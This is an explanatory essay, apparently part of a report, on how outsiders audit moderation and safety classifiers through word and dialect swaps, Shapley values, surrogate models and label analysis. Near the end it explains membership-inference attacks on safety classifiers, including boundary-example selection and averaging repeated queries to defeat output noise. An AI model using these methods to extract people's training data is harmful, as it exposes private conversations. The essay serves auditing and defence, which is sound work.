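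Another possibility is that Google's service gives high scores to texts about any religion. It would then wrongly flag many texts about both Muslims and Christians, and swapping one group for the other would change the scores too little to reveal the problem. Some evidence for this is that "christians" was among the five word groups that contributed most to Google's false positives on HateXplain. An auditor could test for it by adding a third version of each sentence that names a group with no religious meaning, such as left-handed people. If both religious versions score much higher than the third, the service overreacts to religion in general.

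### When a swap changes the meaning

All of these comparisons assume that the two versions deserve the same score, which is sometimes false. Changing "That's so gay" to "That's so straight" removes a common insult, and "white power" is a racist slogan in a way that "black power" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. One of the natural sentences in *Lost in Moderation* accuses Jews of running the government, which is an old antisemitic conspiracy theory. The same accusation against Christians has no comparable history, so a good classifier should score the original higher. Names raise the same problem. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that comparing someone to Hitler should not get the same score as comparing them to Gandhi.

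Treating every difference as bias can make a classifier worse. Garg and colleagues trained a model to give nearly equal scores to versions of a comment that differed only in the group named. It missed 83 toxic comments that the original model had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that in 27 of the 83, changing the group should change the verdict. To limit this problem, Garg's and Hartmann's teams both analysed harmless texts separately, since swapping the group in a harmless sentence seldom produces an attack, although changing "black power" to "white power" does.

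Some identities also lack a good counterpart. *Lost in Moderation* pairs "Arabic", which is mostly the name of a language, with "Christian". It also pairs "trans" with "straight", although many trans people are straight, and "disability" with "ability", which would turn a sentence about someone's disability into praise. Part of any difference in score then comes from the mismatch between the words.

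An auditor can avoid choosing a counterpart by comparing the text with and without the identity term. *Automated Ableism* (2023) used a similar approach for disability, the group missing from Dixon and colleagues' templates. Adding disability terms lowered a sentence's score by 0.25 in one tool that rates how positive a text is, and by 0.21 in another. These tools aren't safety classifiers, but the same test would work on one. However, this comparison mixes the effect of mentioning disability with the effect of mentioning any group. The version about left-handed people would help separate the two here too.

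Swapping one word can also leave other signs of identity in place. In an example from *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022), "She", "Christian" and "Church" all carry information about the person. Replacing only "Christian" with "Muslim" produces an odd sentence about a Muslim at church. A small difference in score might then mean that the classifier ignores religion, or that it relies on "church". The paper proposes replacing all such words together, which produces more natural sentences, but the auditor can no longer tell which words caused a difference.

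### Swapping the dialect

Swapping a single word can't change a text's dialect, because dialect is spread over the whole text. Earlier research mostly compared different texts. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Those tweets may also have differed from the others in content. An auditor can now use a language model to rewrite the same text in another dialect.

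In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 image-generator prompts, about half of them harmful, in five English dialects. They ran all versions through OpenAI's moderation endpoint and two open filters, NSFW-T and LatentGuard. In Standard American English, NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts, and OpenAI's endpoint caught 30.0% of the harmful ones. The table shows how these rates changed, in percentage points.

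| Dialect | Harmless prompts flagged by NSFW-T | Harmful prompts caught by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| African American | +16.8 | −3.1 |
| Chicano | +28.2 | −1.9 |
| Singaporean | +5.7 | −1.5 |
| Indian | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Jamaican | −7.5 | −4.6 |

So a person who writes in African American English would have more harmless requests blocked by NSFW-T, while OpenAI's endpoint would miss more harmful ones. LatentGuard caught 15.1 points more of the harmful prompts in African American English. That is not an error in itself, though Kim and colleagues count it as over-flagging. The better evidence against LatentGuard is that it also flagged more of the harmless prompts, a rise of 4.3 points from 3.8%.

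Any unusual spelling might cause a classifier to make errors, so Kim and colleagues added a control. They inserted random typing errors into the standard prompts until these differed from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did, as measured by a separate language model. For NSFW-T, the typos barely changed the share of harmless prompts flagged, so unfamiliar spelling can't explain the 28-point rise for Chicano English. The control gives weaker support to the researchers' conclusion about OpenAI's endpoint, because typos matched to Jamaican English lowered its detection rate by 2.8 points, more than half of the 4.6-point drop for the dialect itself.

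The quality of the rewriting is a bigger concern, because no native speakers checked it. In one example, the NSFW-T score for a harmless description of an unmade bed rose from 0.07 to 0.69, but the rewritten version also called the bed "all messed up". The filter may have reacted more to the added slang than to the dialect's grammar. Kim and colleagues translated all the prompts back with a different language model and found almost no change in toxicity or meaning. But on a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, the harmless Chicano prompts scored only 0.61 against their originals, barely above the 0.56 for two unrelated harmless prompts. That dialect also produced the largest effect. The similarity measure may handle dialects badly, so this doesn't prove that the meaning changed, but an auditor should have speakers of the dialect read at least a sample.

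Human-written pairs are better where they exist. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which score answers during a chatbot's training, on both machine-translated and human-written texts. The models' agreement with human preferences was four percent lower on average for African American Language than for White Mainstream English.

The same approach works outside English. When Kim and colleagues changed harmful prompts from Standard German to Bavarian, the share that OpenAI's endpoint caught fell from 31.9% to 24.1%. When they changed them from Modern Standard Arabic to Egyptian Arabic, it fell from 27.7% to 25.2%. Results for harmless prompts did not change significantly in either language.

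### Changing the speaker

An auditor can also keep the text the same and change its stated author. If a user tells a chatbot about their religion or politics, a guard model that reads the whole conversation receives that information too. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that a chatbot's refusal rate varied with the user's stated political affiliation. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) instead varies the group a request is about and counts refusals. In both cases, a refusal could come from the chatbot's own training or from a separate guard model, so an auditor has to send the same conversations directly to the guard to test it.

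Many people never state their identity but reveal it in how they write. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) therefore compares chatbots' responses to users who state their identity with their responses to those who only signal it through dialect. A guard model could treat every stated identity equally and still penalise a dialect, so an audit needs to test both.

With reclaimed slurs, the right verdict may depend on who is speaking. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) asked members of the relevant communities whether they would report posts containing slurs, first assuming that the author belonged to the group and then assuming that the author didn't. For two of the three slurs, Perspective API's scores were closer to the answers for outsiders. The community members also disagreed a great deal among themselves. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.18 for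 authors inside the group and 0.15 for authors outside it.

A classifier that gives a post containing a slur the same score whoever wrote it would have no gap, but it would ignore whether the author belongs to the group the slur targets, which many readers care about. If the classifier instead allowed slurs from anyone who claimed to belong to that group, people who wanted to abuse the group could make the same claim.

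## Can outsiders explain why the classifier errs?

If a classifier flags "Muslims fight poverty" as hate, an auditor may want to know which of the three words pushed the score over the threshold. A developer who wants to fix the mistake also needs to know what in the classifier's training made it react to those words. Outsiders can learn a good deal about the words' effect by querying the classifier, but they will find it much harder to explain the training's effect, because the operator keeps the examples, labels and instructions secret.

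### Dividing a score among the words

Swapping "Muslims" for another group tests one word that the auditor picked in advance. Shapley values measure how much every word in a text contributes to the classifier's score. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players.

The auditor hides every possible combination of words and records the score of what remains. The scores in this example are invented.

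| Text sent | Score |
|---|---|
| ___ ___ ___ | 0.10 |
| Muslims ___ ___ | 0.30 |
| ___ fight ___ | 0.20 |
| ___ ___ poverty | 0.06 |
| Muslims fight ___ | 0.70 |
| Muslims ___ poverty | 0.26 |
| ___ fight poverty | 0.10 |
| Muslims fight poverty | 0.60 |

Now imagine revealing the words one at a time, which is possible in six different orders. In two of them "Muslims" comes first and raises the score by 0.20, from 0.10 to 0.30. In one order it follows "fight" and adds 0.50, and in another it follows "poverty" and adds 0.20. In the remaining two it comes last and adds 0.50. The Shapley value of "Muslims" is the average:

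(0.20 + 0.20 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.50 + 0.50) / 6 = 0.35

The same calculation gives 0.22 for "fight" and −0.07 for "poverty". The three values add up to 0.50, which is the difference between the score of the full sentence and the score with every word hidden.

The identity term contributes most, but the average doesn't show how much its effect depends on the other words. "Muslims" adds 0.20 by itself and 0.50 next to "fight". Another classifier might start at 0.10 and add 0.35 whenever "Muslims" appears, 0.22 for "fight" and −0.07 for "poverty". It would have the same Shapley values for this sentence but would score "Muslims" alone at 0.45 instead of 0.30. So two classifiers can have the same explanation for one text and score another differently.

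The amount of computation also grows quickly, since three words have eight versions and twenty words have more than a million. SHAP, the usual software for this, therefore estimates the values from only some of the versions.

### The errors of five services

In the third experiment of *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues ran SHAP on the same five commercial services. To save queries, they analysed only the ToxiGen and HateXplain texts that each service had misclassified. This still took more than a million queries, including two weeks of continuous requests to Perspective and Microsoft. They then grouped similar words, such as "women", "woman" and "female", and ranked the groups by their average contribution.

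Identity terms were among the top causes of wrongful flags. For OpenAI's endpoint on ToxiGen, the top five causes were the words "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". Of the top 50 for Google, 26 were identity terms. When services missed hate on ToxiGen, positive words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" had often lowered the score.

This can be consistent with the swapping experiment, in which OpenAI's service appeared to be the least biased. Swapping compares "Muslim" with "Christian", while a Shapley value compares each word with a hidden one. If both words raise the score by 0.2, swapping them leaves the score unchanged, but both Shapley values are high. OpenAI's top five includes both religions, which fits this explanation.

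The rankings have two weaknesses. First, they cover only errors, so they can't show that identity terms matter more in errors than in correct verdicts. A wrongly flagged text will nearly always contain something that raised its score, and "gay" might raise the scores of correctly flagged texts just as much. Second, the rankings use averages, so a word that occurs once can outrank a common one. This may be why the lists include "penguin" and word fragments such as "uts", which explain very little.

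Two of the researchers also read a random 5% of the errors (928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives). They saw each text with its words coloured by their contribution, and assigned each error to a category based on earlier research. The table gives each category's share of a service's false positives or false negatives.

| Category | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
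| Flagged: neutral text with an identity term | 20% | 15% | 18% | 27% | 6% |
| Flagged: descriptive statement | 16% | 12% | 35% | 9% | 16% |
| Flagged: slur | 16% | 13% | 5% | 16% | 23% |
| Flagged: counter-speech | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 9% |
| Missed: implicit hate | 23% | 19% | 24% | 28% | 24% |
| Missed: group named indirectly | 15% | 12% | 8% | 9% | 8% |

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services rely too heavily on identity terms. The table supports this better for Microsoft than for Perspective, whose wrongful flags more often involved slurs.

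The two coders' agreement was 0.61 for false positives and 0.59 for false negatives, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those figures come from a tenth of the sample, about 93 and 109 texts, which the coders judged separately after two rounds of practice and discussion. The figures exclude any text that either coder marked "unsure", a code used for roughly 9% to 18% of each service's errors. The coders split another 70% of the sample, so only one person judged each of those texts. An agreement of about 0.6 is respectable for such a difficult judgment, but differences of a few percentage points between services probably mean little.

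The hand coding also depends on SHAP, so it can't independently check the SHAP results. If the display highlighted only the identity term in a neutral text, the coders put the error in the identity-term category. If the Shapley values were misleading, some errors will be in the wrong category.

### Texts that nobody writes

One reason to doubt the SHAP values is how SHAP hides words. Hartmann and colleagues replaced each hidden word with the placeholder "[MASK]". BERT's developers trained it to treat this placeholder as a missing word, but a commercial service may treat it as an odd string of characters. A comment with half its words replaced this way doesn't resemble anything people post, so the classifier may score it almost arbitrarily.

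These scores affect the result even though no user will ever send such a text. Suppose the service in the example gave three placeholders a score of 0.30 instead of 0.10. The Shapley values would then add up to 0.30 rather than 0.50, even though the score for "Muslims fight poverty" stayed the same.

An auditor can delete words instead, but that may change the meaning. Deleting "not" from "Gay people are not vermin" turns it into an attack. Substituting ordinary words, as in "Teachers fight poverty", keeps the sentence natural, but the result depends on which substitutes the auditor picks. Auditors can guard against these problems by trying several methods and trusting only the words that rank high in all of them.

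Outsiders can also test an explanation by using it to predict how the classifier will score new sentences. If "Muslims" next to "fight" causes the flag, "Muslims fight malaria" should score high, while "Teachers fight malaria" and "Muslims cure malaria" should score lower. This test takes three queries and uses only sentences a person might write.

### Readable copies

Shapley values explain the classifier's decision on one text at a time. To describe a whole policy, an auditor can train a surrogate model on the classifier's answers. BAFA's surrogates were unreadable, which didn't matter because they only had to predict gaps between groups. A surrogate that describes a policy has to be in a readable form, such as a table that assigns points to phrases.

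The auditor then measures the surrogate's fidelity, meaning how often it gives the same verdict as the classifier on texts it wasn't trained on. Fidelity is different from accuracy because the auditor wants a surrogate that repeats the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier is right about 80 of 100 comments, a perfect copy has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 80%. A model that is right about 95 can agree with the classifier on at most 85, so it's a worse description of the classifier.

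High fidelity can also be meaningless. If the classifier flags 3% of comments, a surrogate that never flags anything agrees with it 97% of the time. It is therefore better to report agreement separately for flagged and allowed comments.

Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, built readable surrogate models of moderation decisions in 97 Reddit communities, using comments from 2016 and 2017. They copied moderators, but the same method applies to a classifier. Their model splits each comment into a passage and the remainder, scores the two separately and adds the scores. The trained model can therefore score a single phrase, and the researchers used it to make a table of scored phrases for each of 60 communities.

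A version of the readable model limited to three words at a time had an F1 score of 0.69 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.81 for an ordinary BERT model that used whole comments. The readable model reached 0.80 when it could use longer passages. So short phrases account for many of the moderators' decisions, but others depend on longer passages.

The tables show how moderators apply written rules in practice. In a fantasy football community, phrases such as "should I use" strongly predicted removal, probably because such questions tend to break a rule against threads about one's own team. Knowing the written rules was not enough to predict removals there. ChatGPT had an F1 score of 0.48 with the rules in its prompt, while BERT, trained on past decisions, had 0.82.

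A surrogate can also be wrong about the policy. Kim and colleagues noticed that the word "mod", short for moderator, scored high in many communities. They had chatbots write 50 comments that mentioned a mod without criticizing anyone, and 16 of the 60 surrogates flagged all 50. The researchers took this as a sign that many communities barely tolerate discussion of moderators. They also pointed out that in 16% of communities, moderators had removed more than 90% of comments containing the word.

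That evidence is weaker than it looks. Removed comments made up half of the dataset but only about 5% of comments on Reddit. If the 90% comes from the balanced dataset, as it seems to, the corresponding removal rate on Reddit would be about 32%. The test with 50 comments also tested the surrogates, not the moderators. Kim and colleagues warn that such models may learn accidental patterns instead of what moderators intend. An auditor of a live classifier can avoid this problem by sending the 50 comments to the classifier itself.

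In *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained language models as surrogates to predict which English tweets were censored in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia. The best models had F1 scores of about 93 out of 100 overall, and about 86 for India and Russia. They then calculated Shapley values on one of these surrogates. This avoids the cost of querying a commercial service, but the values describe the surrogate and may not describe the censor. If "Kashmir" and "India" nearly always occur together in censored tweets, a surrogate could rely on one word and the censor on the other, and they would still agree on almost every tweet.

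Yadav and colleagues also asked language models to explain why a post should be moderated, and had people evaluate the explanations. But a convincing explanation isn't necessarily the real one. Without training on past decisions, GPT-4o-mini predicted the censorship with an average accuracy of only 53.6%, so a model can evidently write a plausible reason for a decision it couldn't have predicted.

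### From decisions to written rules

A table of phrases can't express a rule like "allow insults when the writer is quoting them". Language models can propose such rules in plain English. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, developed a way to test whether the proposals are any good. They start with pairs of chatbot answers and a record of which answer someone preferred. Their method has five steps:

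1. A language model looks at each pair and suggests principles that could explain the choice.
2. The software groups principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each principle to the pairs, and the software counts how often this reproduces the original choice.
5. The software keeps the principles that help most.

The result is a short list of rules. A language model then applies the whole list to new pairs to measure how well the rules describe the original choices. An auditor could adapt the method to a classifier by pairing texts and treating the higher-scoring text as the preferred one.

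In a test with invented preferences, such as cats over dogs, the method often recovered rules close to the real ones. A harder test used human judgments that the researchers had reversed, so that the worse answer counted as preferred. GPT-4o's choices matched 34% of the reversed judgments without rules and 61% with the generated rules. The rules contained real information but left 39% of the judgments unexplained.

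Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their lists lose information and that different lists can fit the same data. A list's meaning also depends on the model applying it. In a smaller version of the reversed test, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with the same rules that helped GPT-4o. By default, the method also discards principles that apply to less than 10% of the pairs. That threshold makes sense for general preferences, but it would remove most of the exceptions in a moderation policy. For example, the rule an auditor most wants to find might be one about reclaimed slurs that applies to only one comment in a thousand.

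*CHAIRO* (2026) applies a similar idea to moderation. A language model retrieves or generates cases similar to a new post, works out a rule from them and applies it to the post. The system is designed to improve moderation, so its rules explain its own verdicts, not those of an existing secret classifier. An auditor would still have to measure the rules' fidelity to that classifier.

### When researchers can see the data

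None of these methods shows how a classifier came to follow a rule. Researchers have answered that question best when they had the training data. Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw had a toxicity classifier that had learned to treat the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity. They could count the words in the 127,820 Wikipedia comments used to train it, and they reported that "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in their test set, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic.

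To test this diagnosis, Dixon and colleagues retrained the model after adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the overrepresented terms. They assumed that these passages were harmless, and 99.5% of the 1,000 they checked were. They also trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages, in case any extra text would help. On the template sentences, the average AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960 with the targeted passages and fell to 0.946 with the random ones. The improvement is small, but each figure is an average over ten training runs, and performance on ordinary comments hardly changed.

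An outsider can't do this experiment on a secret classifier. Even for an insider, a repair that works doesn't fully prove the diagnosis. Extra harmless passages would also help if the original problem had been wrong labels, because the new passages would dilute the mislabeled ones.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) focused mainly on labels in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. In their example, Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although the second sentence means the same thing in African American English. To find the source of such differences, they examined two public collections of labelled tweets. In one, the more a tweet's vocabulary resembled African American English, the more likely annotators were to call it offensive (a correlation of 0.42). A model trained on that collection labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets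 in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English.

The correlation alone doesn't show that the annotators were at fault. The tweets came from a search for about 1,000 terms from a hate speech database. If speakers of African American English use some of those words harmlessly, the search would have selected an unusual sample of their tweets. So Sap and colleagues kept the tweets fixed and changed the instructions. Annotators rated whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone, from 0 (no) to 1 (yes), and some saw a note about the tweet's dialect or the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, the average rating fell from 0.55 without a note to 0.44 with either note.

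This is good evidence that instructions affect labels. It doesn't prove that 0.44 is correct, since, as the researchers acknowledge, some annotators may have given lower ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. It also doesn't show how much of the model's bias came from the labels and how much from the choice of tweets.

The choice of annotators also matters. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) studied how raters' identity affects their labels. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* compared Perspective with the opinions of 17,280 people. When Perspective rated a comment as 90% likely to be toxic, only half of the participants agreed. This could mean that the model was wrong, or that it accurately reproduced the opinions of annotators who differed from the participants.

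### Perspective's labels

Perspective was fairly open, so Rieder and Skop (2021) could study it in *The fabrics of machine moderation* through interviews with people on the project, developer documentation and public code. They had no access to Jigsaw's key decisions. Part of the annotation scheme has also been public since 2017, so in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues could compare it with the public definition.

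The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but annotators needed only one of the two. The difference matters for comments that meet only one condition.

| Comment | Public definition | Annotation scheme |
|---|---|---|
| An insult that drives a newcomer away | toxic | toxic |
| A rude joke between friends that bothers nobody | not toxic | toxic |
| A courteous but gruesome story that empties a cat forum | not toxic | toxic |
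| A polite question about cat food | not toxic | not toxic |

An auditor who uses the public definition will count a flag on the rude joke as the model's error. But the model may have learned its labels correctly, in which case the error lies in the annotation instructions. Queries could not have established this, because high scores for friendly rude jokes would fit either a model that had learned the annotation scheme or one that had learned the public definition but gave too much weight to swearing.

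No document shows what caused most of Perspective's other biases. Hartmann and colleagues mention an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Jigsaw may have had too few Hindi examples, its annotators may not have recognised the word, or the guidelines may have worked badly in Hindi. The excessive flagging of African American English could likewise come from the annotators, their instructions or the texts they saw. Hartmann and colleagues call such disparities "measurable but not explicable" from outside.

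Years earlier, Jigsaw's own researchers had listed several possible sources of bias in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019): the makeup of a site's users, the biases of the people labelling comments and the way developers choose which comments to label. The paper measures bias "regardless of the source", which is a reasonable way to find out whether a model is biased but doesn't show what the developer should change.

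Outsiders do have some information about annotation. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, Jigsaw published the individual judgments of almost 9,000 raters for one of its datasets, with three to ten raters for most comments. Outsiders can use this to see where raters disagreed. But the live service used far more data (38 million records, according to Hartmann and colleagues), and Jigsaw retrained it without a changelog. A bias in the live service might therefore not come from the published dataset.

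### Two training sets, one behaviour

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues suggested that training datasets overwhelmingly label sentences containing "gay" as hate speech. They inferred this from the large gap between the scores for "gay" and "straight". It's a plausible guess, since Dixon and colleagues found something similar in Jigsaw's early data. But even if it's right, it isn't enough to decide how to fix the classifier.

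In a very simple classifier, the score for a comment containing "gay" could be the share of training comments with that word that annotators labelled toxic. Two developers might each have 100 training comments containing the word.

- Developer A collected 60 insults and 40 harmless comments, and the annotators labelled all of them correctly.
- Developer B collected 20 insults and 80 harmless comments, but the annotators labelled half of the harmless ones toxic.

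Both training sets have 60 toxic labels, so both classifiers give "I am a gay man" a score of 0.60 and flag it at a threshold of 0.5. Outsiders cannot tell the two classifiers apart with any query. The table shows how three repairs would change the score.

| Repair | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the labels | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Add 100 harmless comments, labelled by the same annotators | 0.30 | 0.55 |
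| Add 100 harmless passages without asking annotators | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Correcting the labels doesn't help developer A, whose labels were already right. Adding more comments helps developer B only a little, because the same annotators wrongly label half of them too. The score falls only to 110/200, or 0.55, and the classifier still flags the sentence.

Adding passages without asking annotators to label them, as Dixon and colleagues did, lowers the score in both cases but leaves developer B's 40 wrong labels in the data. In a real dataset, the same annotators would probably have mislabelled comments about other groups too, and the added passages would not help with those.

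Correcting developer B's labels also requires knowing why they were wrong. If the annotators were careless or prejudiced, new annotators might fix the problem. If the guidelines told them to mark anything that could upset a reader, new annotators with the same guidelines would produce much the same labels.

Real classifiers read whole sentences, so models trained on the two datasets might behave differently. A good model trained on A's data could learn from the 40 harmless comments that "I am a gay man" is fine, whereas B's data would teach it the opposite about half the time. An auditor who finds that a classifier treats insults and harmless statements about gay people almost identically might therefore suspect the labels. This is only weak evidence, because a less capable model trained on A's data could fail in the same way. An auditor with access to the weights can learn more about how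 the model classifies comments, but not who labelled the training data or what instructions they had.

Operators could supply much of the missing evidence without publishing anyone's comments. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release Perspective's annotation guidelines and the model versions for each language when the service closes. Dixon and colleagues' table shows how often each identity term appears in toxic comments and in all comments, without including any comment text. A similar table from an operator would show whether a term is overrepresented among comments labeled toxic. To tell the two developers' problems apart, an operator could have new annotators relabel a few hundred of the comments that contain the term, using revised guidelines. If many of the toxic labels changed, the old labels would be the likely cause, but if hardly any did, the operator should look at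 how it collected the comments.

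## Can outsiders tell what was in the training data?

An auditor who can't see the training data can still try to find out whether a particular text was in it. Models tend to give more confident answers on examples they learned from than on similar new ones, and the difference sometimes shows in their scores. Researchers call a test based on this difference "membership inference". They call texts in the training data "members" and all other texts "non-members".

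Outsiders may want to know what was in the training data for several reasons. If the developer trained the classifier on HateCheck, a high HateCheck score is almost no evidence that the classifier works well. If the developer used the tweets that Sap and colleagues examined, the classifier may have learned the labels' bias against African American English. Someone who has withdrawn permission to use their posts may also want to check that the developer has stopped using them.

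*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that tests for whether a record was in the training data could work on classifiers trained with commercial services from Google and Amazon, using only black-box access. One of its datasets consisted of hospital discharge records, where membership alone reveals that someone was in hospital.

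### Two scores

The simplest test of whether a text was in the training data uses the loss score, log f(x)<sub>y</sub>, where x is the text, y is its label, and f(x)<sub>y</sub> is the probability the classifier gives to that label. Training raises this probability for the training examples. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) explains that examples with a high probability are therefore more likely, on average, to have been in the training data.

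The trouble is that some texts are easy. Any decent classifier will be almost certain that "I will kill you tonight" is a threat, whether or not it has seen the sentence before. The likelihood-ratio score corrects for this by subtracting the score of a reference model, which is a similar model that did not learn from the text:

log f(x)<sub>y</sub> − log f<sub>ref</sub>(x)<sub>y</sub>

The probabilities in this example are invented, and both texts have the label "violating".

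| Text | Audited classifier | Reference model | Loss score | Likelihood-ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I will kill you tonight | 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Some people should stay off our streets | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.36 | 0.85 |

The threat is more likely to have been in the training data according to the loss score, but the likelihood-ratio score favors the vaguer comment, because the reference model has a high loss on it and the audited classifier doesn't. One explanation is that the audited classifier was trained on that comment.

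### Safety classifiers trained for the purpose

Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026) describe *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* as the first systematic study of such tests on safety classifiers. They trained all the classifiers themselves and tested no deployed service. They started from four open language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and used five public datasets. These included harmful requests, attempts to trick chatbots, ordinary chatbot conversations, emotional-support dialogues and therapy transcripts.

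For each task, the researchers trained two classifiers, A and B, on separate sets of 800 to 5,000 examples. To attack A, they mixed examples from both training sets and tried to identify the ones A was trained on, using B as the reference model. They then attacked B the same way, with A as the reference.

The table shows how well each score separated members from non-members (measured by AUC) for the 3-billion-parameter model. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights. LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources, trains only a small set of added weights.

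| What the classifier reads | Loss, LoRA | Likelihood ratio, LoRA | Loss, full | Likelihood ratio, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Long conversations | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Several conversations by one user | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| All three kinds | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

The loss score was close to chance except on the fully fine-tuned classifiers for single requests. The likelihood-ratio score did better, but it was also near chance for long conversations after full fine-tuning. A likely reason is that the safe and unsafe conversations came from different datasets, so a classifier may be able to tell them apart by style with little memorization.

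These AUCs probably overstate what an auditor could achieve. The non-members in the attack on A were training examples for B, the reference model, so B was unusually confident about them, which lowered their likelihood-ratio scores. In a real audit, most non-members would be new to both models. By symmetry, using B's training examples as non-members roughly doubles the average gap between members' and non-members' scores. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, halving that gap would lower an AUC of 0.66 to about 0.58.

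### Targeting the difficult texts

Hughes and colleagues' main idea was to test only texts on which a classifier is naturally unsure. They trained a third classifier on separate data and, for each label, kept the 20 members and 20 non-members for which this classifier gave the correct label the lowest probability. They call these boundary examples, although some may lie well on the wrong side of the boundary. A mislabeled text would be a good candidate, since a classifier is unlikely to reproduce the wrong label unless it has memorized it.

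For members labelled safe, this selection raised the AUC by 0.12 to 0.16 with LoRA and by 0.02 to 0.13 with full fine-tuning. For those labelled unsafe, it raised the AUC by 0.04 to 0.08 with LoRA and by 0.08 to 0.18 with full fine-tuning. In the main result, on a classifier that detects users who may need emotional support, the attack recovered 19% of the training conversations flagged as showing distress, at a 5% false positive rate. Hughes and colleagues report that this is 3.5 times what the best standard methods recover.

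That comparison is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, where the ordinary likelihood-ratio attack, without any selection, recovers 18.9% on one of the emotional-support classifiers. Dividing 19% by 3.5 gives about 5.4%, roughly what guessing would achieve at a 5% false positive rate. The comparison may have been with the weaker loss score. The 19% also represents only about four of 20 conversations. The conversations are meant to represent users in distress, but they came from crowd workers and therapy transcripts, and the researchers acknowledge that their conversation datasets are synthetic.

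In a further experiment, the researchers trained classifiers to separate real Reddit posts in a depression forum from posts in four other health forums. The ordinary likelihood-ratio attack had an AUC of 0.61 to 0.65, and the boundary version reached 0.87. This is better evidence that the method could expose text real people wrote, but the boundary set again had only 20 examples per label.

Vulnerability also varied by category of harm. For requests about "Controversial Topics", the AUC was between 0.66 and 0.73 in all four models, and hate speech reached 0.74 in one of them. Financial crime, drug abuse and privacy violations ranged from 0.55 to 0.69 in that model. Hughes and colleagues suggest that categories requiring subjective judgment leak more because a classifier has to memorize cases that no general rule settles. The ranges overlap, so the pattern is plausible but not firm. If it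 holds, membership tests would work best on the disputed comments that auditors most want to know about.

How the developer prepares the data also affects how well outsiders can tell what was in it. Developers with few examples of distress may copy them to balance the training set. Doubling the examples by copying raised the boundary AUC by 0.11, and quadrupling them raised it by 0.14, to as high as 0.955 in one case. Adding paraphrases instead of exact copies lowered the AUC by 0.08 to 0.10 from its original level and still made the classifier more accurate.

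Adding random noise to the classifier's outputs also helped. Small amounts lowered the AUC by two to five percentage points and reduced accuracy by less than one point. A larger amount lowered the AUC from 0.87 to 0.70 for the smallest model. But if a service draws new noise for every request, an attacker can send the same text a hundred times and average the results, which cuts the noise to a tenth. To prevent this, the operator would have to give each text the same noise every time or limit repeated requests.

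### What a flag is worth

A 5% false positive rate means that the test flags 5% of non-members. Hughes and colleagues wrongly describe it as meaning that 5% of the flagged candidates are false alarms. As with moderation, the share of flags that are correct also depends on how common members are.

The table applies the headline rates to 10,000 candidate texts.

| Candidates that are members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Flags that are correct |
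|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 950 | 250 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 190 | 450 | 30% |
| 100 | 19 | 495 | 3.7% |

The general formula, which Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) use in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, is

precision = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

where *p* is the share of candidates that are members, TPR is the share of members flagged, and FPR is the false positive rate.

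An even split is sometimes realistic. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) gives the example of someone who knows that a person took part in one of two medical studies but not which one. An auditor who picks comments from the open web has much worse odds, because even a large training set contains only a tiny fraction of what people have posted.

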